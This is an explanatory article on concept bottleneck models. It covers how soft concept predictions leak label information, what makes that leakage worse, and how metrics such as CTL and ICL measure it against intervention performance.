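# Concept leakage in concept bottleneck models, and autoregressive concept prediction as a remedy

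## What is a concept bottleneck model, and what is it meant to offer?

A concept bottleneck model is a machine-learning model that makes its prediction in two stages. The first stage takes an input, such as a photograph of a bird or a patient's vital signs, and predicts a list of concepts. Concepts are properties with ordinary names, like wing colour or fever, and are usually either present or absent. The second stage uses only that list to predict a label, such as the bird's species or a score for how ill the patient is. The list is the bottleneck because it contains everything the second stage receives about the input, so a person who reads it should be able to see what the prediction is based on.

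An ordinary neural network has no such list and goes from pixels to label through layers of unnamed numbers. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) gave the two-stage design its current name and form, but systems for face recognition and animal identification already worked this way in 2009, before end-to-end networks overtook them in accuracy. The 2020 method takes an existing network, resizes one layer to have exactly one unit per concept, and adds a term to the training loss that pulls each unit towards the annotation for its concept. Each training example therefore needs an input x, concept annotations c and a label y, while the trained model needs only x.

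A concept predictor g maps the input x to k numbers, one per concept, and a label predictor f maps those numbers to the label y, so the whole model computes f(g(x)). In Koh and colleagues' medical example, x is a knee x-ray, the concepts are ten clinical features such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and y is a grade of osteoarthritis severity.

### Soft and hard concepts

For a yes-or-no concept, the concept predictor's raw output is a real number called a logit. The sigmoid function, σ(ℓ) = 1/(1 + e^(−ℓ)), turns a logit ℓ into a probability, so a logit of 0 becomes 0.5 and a logit of 2.2 becomes about 0.9. A concept is called soft if the label predictor receives it as a probability, a logit or some other real number, and hard if the label predictor receives it only as 0 or 1.

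A model with hard concepts still computes probabilities, but uses them differently. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, write its prediction as

p(y|x) = Σ p(c|x) · p(y|c),

where the sum runs over every possible combination of zeros and ones. With 112 concepts there are 2¹¹² combinations, far too many to add up. So they draw 200 random lists of zeros and ones from p(c|x), pass each to the label predictor, and average the answers. The label predictor never receives a 0.9. It receives a 1 in about nine draws out of ten.

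### Three ways to train the two stages

Koh and colleagues compared three training schemes. L_concept is the loss that penalises wrong concepts, and L_label is the loss that penalises wrong labels. Both are summed over the training examples.

- **Independent:** choose g to minimise Σ L_concept(g(x), c), and separately choose f to minimise Σ L_label(f(c), y). The label predictor learns from the true concepts and meets predicted ones only at test time.
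- **Sequential:** choose g in the same way, then choose f to minimise Σ L_label(f(g(x)), y). The label predictor learns from the concept predictor's actual output, errors included.
- **Joint:** choose f and g together to minimise Σ [L_label(f(g(x)), y) + λ · L_concept(g(x), c)].

The weight λ sets how much concept errors count relative to label errors in joint training. As λ approaches 0, the joint scheme turns into an ordinary network that ignores the concept annotations, and as λ grows without limit, it approaches the sequential scheme. Joint training is the only scheme in which label errors can change the concept predictor's output.

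The independent scheme is easy to confuse with hard concepts because both train the label predictor on true concept values, which are zeros and ones. At prediction time, an independently trained soft model passes probabilities to a label predictor trained only on zeros and ones, while a hard model still passes zeros and ones.

Koh and colleagues measured the following errors on the knee x-ray task and a bird-identification task. The knee figures are root-mean-square errors on a grade from 0 to 3.

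| Training scheme | Knee grade error | Bird species error | Average bird concept error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% | none |

The bottleneck doesn't reduce performance on the knee task. On the bird task, it lowers accuracy by more than six percentage points with independent or sequential training, but joint training recovers most of that drop. The joint bird model used λ = 0.01, so the label loss was weighted 100 times as heavily as the concept loss.

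### Reading the reasons and correcting them

The design is meant to let users see the reasons for a prediction. If the model grades a knee as severe, for example, the predicted concepts show whether it detected bone spurs or a narrow joint space. The design is also meant to let users correct a concept and get a new prediction, which is called an intervention.

Havasi and colleagues illustrate an intervention with an animal classifier. It goes like this:

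1. The concept predictor takes a photograph of a cat and outputs "carnivore" 0.9, "two-legged" 0.9 and "claws" 0.8, along with other concepts.
2. From these numbers the label predictor computes a probability of 0.9 for T-Rex and 0.1 for cat.
3. A person looks at the photograph, sees four legs, and sets "two-legged" to 0.0. The other concepts keep their values.
4. The label predictor runs again on the edited list. Cat rises to 1.0 and T-Rex falls to 0.0.

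The same edit also helps explain the prediction, by showing that the model would not have predicted a T-Rex if it had not predicted two legs. This explains the model's behavior rather than cause and effect in the world. In an example from Koh and colleagues, a swollen knee may accompany arthritis without causing it, yet correcting the swelling concept can still improve the predicted grade because the label predictor relies on the correlation.

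If the label predictor takes logits, step 3 needs a workaround, since the logit of a probability of exactly 0 or 1 is infinite. Koh and colleagues set the logit to the 5th percentile of its training values if the concept is absent and to the 95th if it is present. They admit that this choice is rather arbitrary. When they gave the label predictor probabilities instead, interventions on the bird task worked better, but the error before any intervention rose from 19.9% to 22.4%.

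Other ways of bringing concepts into a network do not support this kind of correction. A network can predict both the concepts and the label from shared layers, and it may be very accurate (16.2% error on birds), but editing its concept output does not change the label. Another option is to train an ordinary network and then fit a linear probe, a simple model that predicts the concepts from the network's internal activations. Koh and colleagues found that such probes got about 9% of bird concepts wrong, compared with 3% for the bottleneck models. Even an accurate probe gives no clear way to change one concept inside the network without affecting the rest.

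On the knee x-ray task, replacing two predicted concepts with their true values cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Independent training gave the lowest error when all ten concepts were replaced, which makes sense because its label predictor learned from true concepts. When none were replaced, its error was slightly higher than that of the other two schemes. For a joint model with λ = 0.01 on the same task, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones slightly increased the error. Correcting concepts can therefore make a prediction worse, and accuracy measured before any intervention is little help in predicting when this will happen.

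In these experiments, a program simulated the human user by inserting the annotated concept values, so the simulated user never misjudged a concept. Koh and colleagues call their bird results optimistic for this reason and say that a real test would need careful human studies. The effect of interventions also depends on the choice of concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a study of concept models on synthetic benchmarks, reports that most models gained accuracy from interventions on some concept sets but could lose accuracy when an automated procedure had supplied the concepts.

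In *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) lists three measurable proxies for what a concept bottleneck model is meant to offer: label accuracy, concept accuracy, and intervenability, which is how much correct interventions improve the predicted label. Intervenability is the most informative of the three, because a model could predict every concept correctly but compute its label from something else, and only an intervention would reveal this. Espinosa Zarlenga also points out that interventions can provide hints as well as correct mistakes. For example, a radiologist who already knows of a bone spur can enter it before the model has processed the x-ray.

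Both promises depend on each predicted concept carrying exactly the information its name suggests. In many of these models, the predicted concepts also carry information about the label that the true concepts do not contain, a problem called leakage.

### When do the concepts hold enough information?

The concept list limits how well the label predictor can perform. Three quantities from information theory let us state exactly whether the list is sufficient.

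Entropy measures uncertainty. For a label y with probabilities p(y), it is H(y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y), in bits. A fair coin flip has 1 bit of entropy, and a choice among four equally likely animals has 2. The conditional entropy H(y|c) is the uncertainty about y that remains, on average, once c is known.

Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another: I(y;c) = H(y) − H(y|c). It is zero when the two are independent.

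The conditional mutual information I(y;x|c) = H(y|c) − H(y|c,x) measures how much the input x further reduces uncertainty about the label y once the concepts c are known.

Suppose the label y is cat, dog, ostrich or penguin, each equally likely, and the only concept c is "two-legged". The label starts with 2 bits of uncertainty. The concept separates the mammals from the birds, which removes 1 bit, so I(y;c) = 1. A clear photograph x would identify the animal and remove the other bit, so I(y;x|c) = 1. If c also included "retractable claws", which separates cats from dogs, and "long neck", which separates ostriches from penguins, the concepts would identify the animal without the photograph, and I(y;x|c) would be 0.

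That last equation is the completeness condition. A concept set is complete if

I(y;x|c) = 0,

and incomplete otherwise. Havasi and colleagues call it the Markovian assumption, because it makes x → c → y a Markov chain, in which y depends on x only through c. The condition concerns the data and the choice of concepts, and no amount of training changes it. Nor does it require that the concepts determine the label. If the label is partly random, some uncertainty can remain in a complete set, so long as the input could not have reduced it either.

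When the condition fails, a label predictor that receives only the true concepts has less information about the label than a network that receives the input. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that the condition usually fails in practice, because annotation is expensive and nobody can list in advance every concept a task will need. For example, a label predictor given a set of animal concepts without "scales" will do badly on reptiles, however carefully someone annotates the other concepts.

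### Birds and early warning scores

Havasi and colleagues ran their experiments on two datasets, and both have quirks that affect how to read the results.

The first is the bird dataset from the comparison above, usually called CUB. Wah, Branson and colleagues (2011), in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, collected 11,788 photographs of 200 species and had online crowdworkers mark 312 yes-or-no attributes on each. The attributes fall into 28 groups, such as belly colour, which has 15 options. The marks are noisy because workers disagree, for example about whether a belly is red or reddish-brown. Koh and colleagues cleaned them by majority vote within each species, so if more than half of the crows are marked as having black wings, every crow is given that label. They then kept only the 112 attributes present in at least ten species.

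After the vote, all birds of a species share one list of concepts, including birds whose belly is out of view and females that look nothing like the males. The species therefore determines all 112 annotations, and a concept predictor can score well by recognising the species as a whole, without detecting wing colour or beak shape. A smaller concern is that the test images may overlap with ImageNet, as Caltech warns on the dataset's page. The networks in both bird studies were pretrained on ImageNet, so their absolute accuracies may be somewhat inflated.

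The second dataset comes from the records of patients in critical care at a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012, which Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2016) released in *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database*. Havasi and colleagues used these records to build a task with 796,250 time steps from 17,289 patients. The model uses 13 input features to predict an early warning score, which alerts staff to a patient who may be deteriorating. The score ranges from 0 to 15, giving 16 classes.

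Havasi and colleagues defined the 22 concepts in this task by formula from five vital signs (respiratory rate, oxygen saturation, temperature, blood pressure and heart rate), without annotation by clinicians. Each concept names an abnormality and its severity, such as "mild fever" or "severe hypotension" (very low blood pressure). A mild abnormality adds 1 to the score, a moderate one 2 and a severe one 3. Havasi and colleagues deliberately blurred the boundaries between severities, so a given blood pressure makes "severe hypotension" more or less probable but doesn't determine it. Two patients with the same readings can therefore have different concepts, so no predictor could get every case right, and low accuracies on this task partly reflect that randomness.

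Havasi and colleagues report that the full concept set is complete in both datasets. This is true almost by definition for the warning score, which is a sum over the concepts.

### Two meanings of concept accuracy

"Concept accuracy" can mean two different things. Koh and colleagues average over concepts, so a bird model with a 3.4% error gets 96.6% of its individual yes-or-no answers right. Havasi and colleagues report joint concept accuracy, the share of inputs for which the model gets every concept right.

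Average accuracy per concept can be much higher than the share of inputs for which every concept is correct. If a model predicts each of 112 concepts correctly 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will get all 112 right for only about a third of inputs (0.99¹¹² ≈ 0.32).

Concept errors evidently cluster in some photographs. If they were independent, 96.6% accuracy per concept would imply a joint accuracy of about 2%, but Havasi and colleagues measured 48% when they repeated the independently trained bird model. An average error rate of 3.4% means about four wrong concepts per photograph, so if half the photographs have none, the other half must average seven or eight. This estimate is rough because it combines figures from two studies. The majority vote probably explains much of the clustering, because a network that confuses two species will tend to get every concept on which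 they differ wrong.

Joint accuracy is stricter than per-concept accuracy, especially when there are many concepts. If errors are independent, 40% joint accuracy requires about 96% accuracy on each of the warning score's 22 concepts, but more than 99% on each of the 112 bird concepts.

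## How does information about the label leak through concept predictions?

A yes-or-no concept holds at most one bit of information. A soft concept is a real number, which can hold much more. For example, 0.97 and 0.99 both mean "present", but a label predictor can respond to them differently. If the concept predictor outputs one value for cats and the other for dogs, the label predictor can separate the two animals using a concept they share.

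### A worked example with cats and dogs

Havasi and colleagues illustrate leakage with an animal classifier that uses the concepts "fur" and "tail". Cats and dogs have both, so the true concept values cannot distinguish them. Their example has no numbers, so the figures below are hypothetical.

Suppose half the photographs show cats and half show dogs. Every photograph has the annotation (1, 1). One concept predictor outputs (0.99, 0.99) for all of them. Another tilts its outputs slightly, to (0.99, 0.97) for cats and (0.97, 0.99) for dogs. If a concept is present and the predictor gives it probability p, the usual loss is −ln p, measured in nats (one bit is about 0.69 nats). The losses per photograph are:

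| | Same output for both animals | Tilted outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | −2 ln 0.99 = 0.020 | −ln 0.99 − ln 0.97 = 0.041 |
| Lowest possible label loss | −ln 0.5 = 0.69 | close to 0 |

The tilt raises concept loss by about 0.02 nats and can lower label loss by 0.69 nats. In joint training, it therefore lowers the total loss whenever λ, the weight on concept errors, is below 0.69/0.0204, or about 34. The joint bird model of Koh and colleagues used a λ of 0.01, far below this threshold.

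A smaller tilt adds even less concept loss. With outputs of 0.99 and 0.989, the extra concept loss is only 0.001 nats, and the tilt lowers the total loss for any λ below about 690. This threshold rises without limit as the gap between the outputs shrinks, so the loss function alone does not rule out leakage at any finite λ.

In practice, the label predictor can use the gap only if its output changes steeply enough with its inputs. A simple logistic label predictor has to multiply a difference of 0.02 between "fur" and "tail" by about 230 to reach 99% confidence in "cat", and a difference of 0.001 by about 4,600. Weights that large take a long time to learn, and many training procedures penalise them. If the label predictor receives logits instead of probabilities, a weight of about 4 is enough for the first example, because 0.99 and 0.97 become 4.60 and 3.48.

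Training can produce this code without anyone designing it. Two networks that start from random weights will almost always give cats and dogs slightly different concept values, and training then widens any difference that lowers the total loss. Concept accuracy doesn't reveal the code, because all four outputs are well above 0.5 and a user sees fur and a tail correctly marked as present for both animals.

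Espinosa Zarlenga gives the formal version. Write C_i for the true value of concept i, Ĉ_i for what the model passes on in its place, and Y for the label. Task leakage occurs when

I(Ĉ_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y),

and inter-concept leakage occurs when Ĉ_i holds more information about some other concept C_j than C_i does, so that I(Ĉ_i; C_j) > I(C_i; C_j). In the example, the true value of "fur" is always 1, so it has zero mutual information with the label. The tilted prediction of "fur" has one full bit.

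A concept prediction Ĉ_i can be more informative about the label than the concept itself, because the model computes Ĉ_i from the photograph, which shows ears and a muzzle as well as fur. The prediction can carry any information that the input contains.

### One concept that does the work of ten

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) looked for leakage by training knee x-ray models on a single concept at a time, with λ = 1 for the joint models. They compared each model with a "concept oracle", a label predictor that receives the true value of the same concept. One clinical feature is weak evidence of overall severity, so a model without leakage should make large errors when predicting it.

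With only one concept, the oracle's error ranged from 0.59 to 0.80, depending on the concept. The joint model's error ranged from 0.44 to 0.50, hardly worse than the 0.42 it reached with all ten concepts, so a single concept prediction carried almost as much information about the label as all ten.

Margeloiu and colleagues found that independent and sequential models had errors close to the oracle's, and argued that these training schemes give the concept predictor no incentive to encode the label. However, in their results the sequential models had a lower error than the oracle on nine of the ten concepts, by 0.02 to 0.09, and the same error on the tenth. These gaps are small, but they are in the direction that leakage would produce.

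On the bird task, they also compared how important each concept was to each model and to the oracle when naming a species. They measured agreement with R², which is 1 when two sets of importances match perfectly. Agreement with the oracle was 0.47 for the sequential model and 0.24 for the joint one. So even a user who knows which concepts matter for a species would be a poor judge of which ones the joint model is using.

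Margeloiu and colleagues' best-known result concerns saliency maps, which colour each pixel of a photograph by how strongly it affects a chosen output. For the concept "wing pattern", the maps highlighted the whole bird. For "leg colour", none of three mapping methods highlighted the leg. They concluded that the concepts do not correspond to anything meaningful in the image, but suspected that saliency methods may be ill-suited to these models.

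This mismatch is poor evidence of leakage from the label, because the independent model produced the same kind of map as the joint one, and errors in label prediction never influence an independent model's concept predictor. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) reports similar mismatches and also finds that concepts with similar predicted values often share nearly the same map.

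A simpler explanation is that the bird annotations depend only on the species, which a network can recognise from any part of the bird. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) makes this objection and argues for testing on data where annotators mark a concept as present only if it is visible in the image.

### Why sequential training leaks too

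Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that concept predictions can leak information about the label even in sequential training, where the concept predictor is fully trained before the label is used.

Mahinpei and colleagues tested for leakage using MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. The task was to tell odd digits from even ones, and the only concepts were "is a four" and "is a five". They removed all fours and fives from the training and test images, so both concepts were false for every image and their true values carried no information about the label. A label predictor given only those values should be right half the time. A sequentially trained model that passed concept probabilities to its label predictor was right 69% of the time.

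This happens because a predicted probability reflects how far an input lies from the boundary between "present" and "absent". None of the remaining images is a four, but some look more like a four than others, and the probability varies accordingly. Mahinpei and colleagues compared the concept outputs with the first principal component of the images, the single direction along which they vary most. The correlation was −0.72 for "is a four" and −0.67 for "is a five". Position along that direction predicts whether a digit is odd or even with 86% accuracy. The concept outputs therefore contain rough information about the digit's shape, which the label predictor uses.

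In *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022) demonstrate the same effect with points on a plane. They sampled points around four centres and gave each group a concept value and a label, chosen so that the concept is useless for predicting the label. The concept predictor only has to learn whether a point lies above or below zero on the vertical axis. For illustration, the last column below uses the sigmoid of each centre's height as its predicted probability.

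| Centre of group | True concept | Label | Predicted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −2) | 0 | 0 | 0.12 |
| (1, −1) | 0 | 1 | 0.27 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0.73 |
| (−1, 2) | 1 | 1 | 0.88 |

Given the true concept, both labels are equally likely, but the four probabilities are all different, so a flexible label predictor can recover the label from them. Lockhart and colleagues used a label predictor that copies the majority label of the three nearest training examples, to avoid doubt about whether a second network had trained properly. It reached 86% accuracy on the probabilities and 50% on the same probabilities rounded to 0 or 1. In a version where the concept was absent for every point, accuracy was 98% before rounding and 47% after.

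They also repeated the digit test with threes and fours as the missing digits, and got 67% accuracy from probabilities and 51% from rounded values. When they put the missing digits back, probabilities gave 64% and rounded values gave 60%. The true concepts allow about 60%, since a fifth of the images are threes or fours and guessing the label for the rest is right half the time.

Sequential training passes on only the label information that already varies with distance from the concept boundary. Joint training can shift inputs relative to the boundary so that their distance from it varies with the label, which is why the joint x-ray models leaked so much more. A post on the Alignment Forum, *universality and hidden information in concept bottleneck*, reports the same ordering. Replacing predicted concepts with annotated ones lowered accuracy for both kinds of model, but much more for joint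 ones. The annotations had not gone through a majority vote, so noise in them may account for some of the drop.

### Concepts with no meaning at all

Label information can leak even through concepts that, unlike "four" and "five", have no meaning. Mahinpei and colleagues took 500 images each of the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7, divided the space of pixel values with random planes, and defined each concept by whether an image fell on a given side of a plane. Predicted probabilities for these random concepts were always better than binary concept values at predicting whether a digit was odd or even. As the number of concepts grew, accuracy approached the 99% that a network reached directly from the pixels.

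Label accuracy also improved with hard concept predictions of 0 or 1, which Mahinpei and colleagues took as a sign that hard concepts might leak too. By the definition above, this isn't leakage. A random plane separates some digit shapes from others, so the concept's true value already carries information about the label, and a prediction of 0 or 1 need not add any. The result still shows that a label predictor can be accurate using concepts that no person could interpret, so its accuracy doesn't prove that the concepts explain anything.

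Removing the correlations between concepts did not stop leakage either. Mahinpei and colleagues tested concept whitening, which aligns parts of a network with concepts while forcing those parts to be uncorrelated. The task was to decide whether a digit was less than 4, and the aligned concepts were "is a one" and "is a two". They then trained a separate network to predict concepts from one part at a time. From any part, it could predict "is a one", "is a two" and even "is a three", which was not an aligned concept, with over 95% accuracy.

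Zero correlation excludes only a linear relationship, so two uncorrelated quantities can still share a great deal of information. The purity checks also reduce each part to a single number, while the rest of the network receives the whole grid of activations.

### Weak concept supervision

These early studies showed that leakage happens. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) tested four causes that might make it better or worse.

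The researchers used synthetic data so that they could set exactly how the label depends on the concepts. TabularToy has seven numerical inputs, three concepts and a yes-or-no label. dSprites and 3dshapes contain images of simple shapes; dSprites has five concepts and 8 classes, and 3dshapes has six concepts and 12 classes. The researchers trained each type of model five times and gave it two leakage scores, one for extra information about the label and one for extra information about the other concepts. They counted one type of model as leakier than another if at least one score was clearly higher and the other was no lower.

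The most direct cause is a low λ, the weight on concept errors. As in the cat and dog arithmetic, the smaller λ is, the larger the concept distortion that a given gain on the label can offset during training.

Parisini and colleagues show this in a small example with two concepts, where the label is positive if either concept is present. In a hard model, predictions for the first concept cluster near 0 and 1. In a soft model with λ = 1, these clusters split further according to the label and the second concept. At λ = 0.01, predictions for the first concept are distributed more like the label than like the concept.

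Raising λ reduced leakage on all three datasets, but never to zero. The scores levelled off at a minimum that depended on the type of model. This is expected from the digit test, because a joint model with a very high λ is close to a sequential one, and sequential models leak.

Raising λ too far caused other problems. At λ = 10, 20 and 50, only three of five training runs on TabularToy got above 90% label accuracy, and on 3dshapes the leakage of soft models rose again. The useful range of λ differs between models and has to be found by experiment.

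### Concept values with too much room

Leakage also depends on how much information a concept value can carry beyond yes or no. Parisini and colleagues compared joint models that pass on probabilities with ones that pass on logits. Both leaked heavily at low λ, but as λ rose, leakage fell more slowly in the logit models and levelled off at a higher minimum.

The sigmoid accounts for at least part of this. It squeezes every confident prediction into a narrow band near 0 or 1, where differences are hard for the label predictor to use. A logit is unbounded, so it can go from 5 to 15 while the concept stays "present" and the concept loss barely changes.

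Mahinpei and colleagues had seen a similar effect in a sequential model. Their data had two input features and three mutually exclusive concepts. The true concepts predicted the label with 74.5% accuracy and the raw features with 99.3%. A concept predictor with unbounded outputs gave 95.9%, and the same design with sigmoid outputs gave 89.5%. The unbounded version had hardly altered the geometry of the input, so the label predictor was in effect working from the raw features. The concepts and the label were identical in both cases, so the gap came from the output function, and neither figure measures how relevant the concepts are.

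A vector can carry more information than a single number. A concept embedding model predicts two vectors for each concept, one for presence and one for absence, and passes on a mixture of them weighted by the concept's probability. The concept loss acts only on the probability, so the rest of each vector can encode other information. When Parisini and colleagues plotted the mixed vectors for one concept, the vectors grouped by label at every setting they tried, instead of forming one cluster for present and one for absent. Stronger concept supervision even increased the information each vector carried about the other concepts.

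### Missing concepts

Leakage helps in the cat and dog example only because the concept set is incomplete. If the set also included "retractable claws", the label loss could be close to zero without the tilt, so the tilt would no longer help. Joint training can gain I(y;x|c) by leaking, which is the information about the label that is in the input but not in the concepts.

Mahinpei and colleagues measured this with three independent yes-or-no concepts and a label that is positive when at least two of them are present. They left the third concept out. Given the true values of the other two, the label is certain when they agree, which happens half the time, and equally likely to be positive or negative when they don't, so the best possible accuracy is 75%. (Mahinpei and colleagues put this ceiling at about 83%, but a network they trained on those values reached 75%.) The joint model exceeded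 90% accuracy for every λ up to 0.1.

The outputs for the first and second concepts also carried information about the missing third concept, predicting it with AUCs of 0.75 and 0.74 respectively. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. It should have been 0.5 here because the concepts are independent. Restoring the third concept reduced the leakage, but each output still predicted the other concepts with an AUC of roughly 0.65.

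Parisini and colleagues removed one of three concepts from TabularToy, two of five from dSprites and two of six from 3dshapes. This lowered the accuracy of a label predictor trained on the true concepts from 100% to 79%, 75% and 66%, respectively. They then trained soft joint models on each dataset with the full and reduced concept sets, at low, medium and high λ. The reduced set produced more leakage in eight of the nine comparisons.

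At low λ, the joint models lost almost no label accuracy when the concepts were removed, because leakage supplied the missing information about the label. At high λ, accuracy fell and the extra information about the label mostly disappeared, but the extra information about other concepts remained.

The same pattern appears in label accuracy on real photographs. Espinosa Zarlenga trained soft models on the bird data with different numbers of concepts. Models that could leak little label information, such as independent ones, lost more accuracy than the others when concepts were missing.

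Parisini and colleagues show why this matters with a medical example. In it, a model recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which no concept covers. Training may then cause the value for tumour grade to encode signs of spread as well. If a doctor corrected the grade, the recommendation would change for reasons unrelated to the grade.

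### A label predictor too simple for the task

Concept predictions can leak label information even when the concept set is complete, if the label predictor cannot compute the label from the concepts. Many designers choose a linear label predictor because its weights are easy to inspect, but it only adds up weighted concepts, and some labels are not weighted sums.

Suppose the label is positive when exactly one of two concepts is present. No weighted sum of the true values can express this, since two present concepts always push the sum further than one. But the concept predictor can bend its outputs so that a sum works, as in this made-up example:

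| True concepts | Predicted concepts | Sum | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0.01, 0.01) | 0.02 | negative |
| (1, 0) | (0.99, 0.30) | 1.29 | positive |
| (0, 1) | (0.30, 0.99) | 1.29 | positive |
| (1, 1) | (0.55, 0.55) | 1.10 | negative |

The rule "positive if the sum exceeds 1.2" is now correct in every row, and every predicted concept is still on the right side of 0.5. The concept predictor has performed the part of the computation that the label predictor could not, and inspecting the linear weights would not reveal it.

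Parisini and colleagues tested this by adding interactions between concepts to each dataset's label rule while keeping the label predictor linear. A linear predictor trained on the true concepts was essentially perfect on the original rules but reached only 69%, 81% and 86% on the new ones. Soft joint models leaked more under the new rules in seven of nine comparisons, and a high λ generally did not offset the increase.

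TabularToy, one of the three datasets, is a doubtful test of this cause. Its new rule requires c₁ + c₂ + c₃ − c₁c₂ to be at least 2, which is the same as requiring the third concept and at least one of the other two. A linear predictor can represent this rule exactly, with weights of 1, 1 and 2 and a threshold of 2.5. The 69% on that dataset must therefore have some other source, perhaps incomplete training. The other two datasets have many classes and more complicated rules, so this objection does not directly apply to them.

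When concepts are missing or the label predictor is too simple, the true concepts predict the label poorly and leakage increases. To tell these causes apart, Parisini and colleagues suggest fitting label predictors of increasing complexity to the true concepts before training any concept model. If a flexible predictor succeeds where a linear one fails, the linear one is too simple. If they all fail, the concept set is probably incomplete, and raising λ will not fix it.

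## How is leakage measured, and what harm does it do?

Two models can predict labels and concepts equally well and still behave very differently once a person corrects them. Parisini and colleagues demonstrated this with three matched pairs of models, one pair for each of their synthetic datasets. They compared the models using an intervention score:

S_int = A_true − A_corrected

A_corrected is the model's label accuracy after someone replaces every predicted concept with its true value. A_true is the accuracy of a separate label predictor of the same design trained on true concepts. Using A_true as the reference allows for label predictors that are too simple for the task and so do badly even on true concepts. A score of 0 means the corrected model does as well as its design permits.

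| Dataset | Model | Concept accuracy | Label accuracy | Intervention score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularToy | probabilities, λ = 5 | 99.3% | 99.0% | 0.000 |
| TabularToy | logits, λ = 5 | 99.5% | 99.1% | 0.301 |
| dSprites | logits, λ = 5 | 99.3% | 96.5% | 0.000 |
| dSprites | logits, λ = 0.5 | 99.2% | 96.5% | 0.139 |
| 3dshapes | probabilities, λ = 0.1 | 100% | 100% | 0.000 |
| 3dshapes | probabilities, λ = 0.01 | 100% | 100% | 0.674 |

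Both 3dshapes models get every concept and every label right, so a correction doesn't change any yes-or-no answer. It only turns a value such as 0.97 into exactly 1. With λ = 0.1 this makes no difference, but with λ = 0.01 label accuracy falls from 100% to about 33%.

Parisini and colleagues argue that poor performance under intervention always indicates leakage, while good performance doesn't rule it out. The first claim is a little too strong, because a label predictor trained only on concept values around 0.8 might mishandle an exact 1 simply because that value wasn't in its training data. Intervention performance is also a single number for the whole model, so it can't show which concepts carry the extra information.

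### Extra information in the concept values

Parisini and colleagues therefore measure the information in the concept values directly. Their concepts-task leakage score (CTL) for concept i is

CTL_i = max(0, [I(Ĉ_i; Y) − I(C_i; Y)] / H(Y)),

where C_i is the true concept, Ĉ_i is the value the model passes on, and Y is the label. It is the extra information that the predicted concept holds about the label, as a share of the label's total uncertainty. If the difference is negative, the model has learned the concept badly, and the score is set at 0. The CTL of a whole model is the average over its concepts.

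In the earlier cat and dog example, CTL for the tilted "fur" prediction is 1, the maximum.

The interconcept leakage score (ICL) applies the same idea to a pair of concepts:

ICL_ij = max(0, I(Ĉ_i; Ĉ_j) / √(H(Ĉ_i)H(Ĉ_j)) − I(C_i; C_j) / √(H(C_i)H(C_j))).

The first term measures how much information the two predictions give about each other, and the second measures the same for the two true concepts. A model's ICL is the average over all concept pairs.

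The first term uses two predictions, whereas Espinosa Zarlenga's definition of inter-concept leakage uses one prediction and the true value of another concept, so the two definitions can disagree. With the tilted outputs for cats and dogs, the prediction for "fur" determines the prediction for "tail", because both follow the label. But neither prediction gives any information about the other concept's true value, which is always 1. ICL can therefore rise because two concepts leak the same fact about the label, even if neither prediction holds any information about the other concept's true value.

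Both scores have to be estimated from test data, which Parisini and colleagues do using the distance from each data point to its three nearest neighbours. Two problems limit how far the absolute values can be trusted. The entropy of a continuous variable, unlike that of a coin flip, can be negative, so the scale of ICL for soft concepts depends partly on the estimation method. The estimates are also biased by an amount that depends on the number of dimensions, so Parisini and colleagues do not use them to compare a concept vector with a yes-or-no annotation.

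### Do the scores predict failed corrections?

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues had proposed two other measures in 2023. The oracle impurity score trains a small network for every pair of concepts, to predict the true value of one from the model's value for the other. It then compares the networks' AUCs with those obtained from true concepts:

OIS = (2/k) · ‖π(ĉ, c) − π(c, c)‖,

where k is the number of concepts, each π is a table of AUCs, and the bars mean the square root of the sum of squared differences. The niche impurity score instead tests whether a group of predicted concepts reveals a concept outside the group. Neither score tests directly for extra information about the label.

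To compare the scores, Parisini and colleagues trained 60 or 70 models on each of six versions of their datasets, with λ ranging from very low to high. They correlated each leakage score with the intervention score. A correlation of 1 would mean the leakage score tracks failed corrections perfectly.

| Dataset | Dependence between true concepts | CTL | ICL | Oracle impurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
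| TabularToy | low | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| TabularToy | high | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| dSprites | low | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| dSprites | high | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| 3dshapes | low | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| 3dshapes | high | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.70 |

CTL has a higher correlation than the oracle score in all six rows. ICL's correlation is slightly lower than the oracle score's in three of them, although Parisini and colleagues claim it is higher in every row. CTL's lowest correlation, 0.54, has a p-value of 0.059, which misses the usual threshold of 0.05, but they call all six significant. All three scores do worse when the true concepts depend strongly on each other, as they often do in real data.

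The wide range of λ makes high correlations easier to get. Models with a low λ leak more and respond worse to corrections, so almost any measure that falls steadily as λ rises would correlate with the intervention score.

The matched pairs are a harder test, because λ differs less within a pair, or not at all, and accuracy is almost the same. CTL and ICL identified the leakier model in all three pairs with little uncertainty. The oracle score varied too much when recalculated on the same model to support a conclusion.

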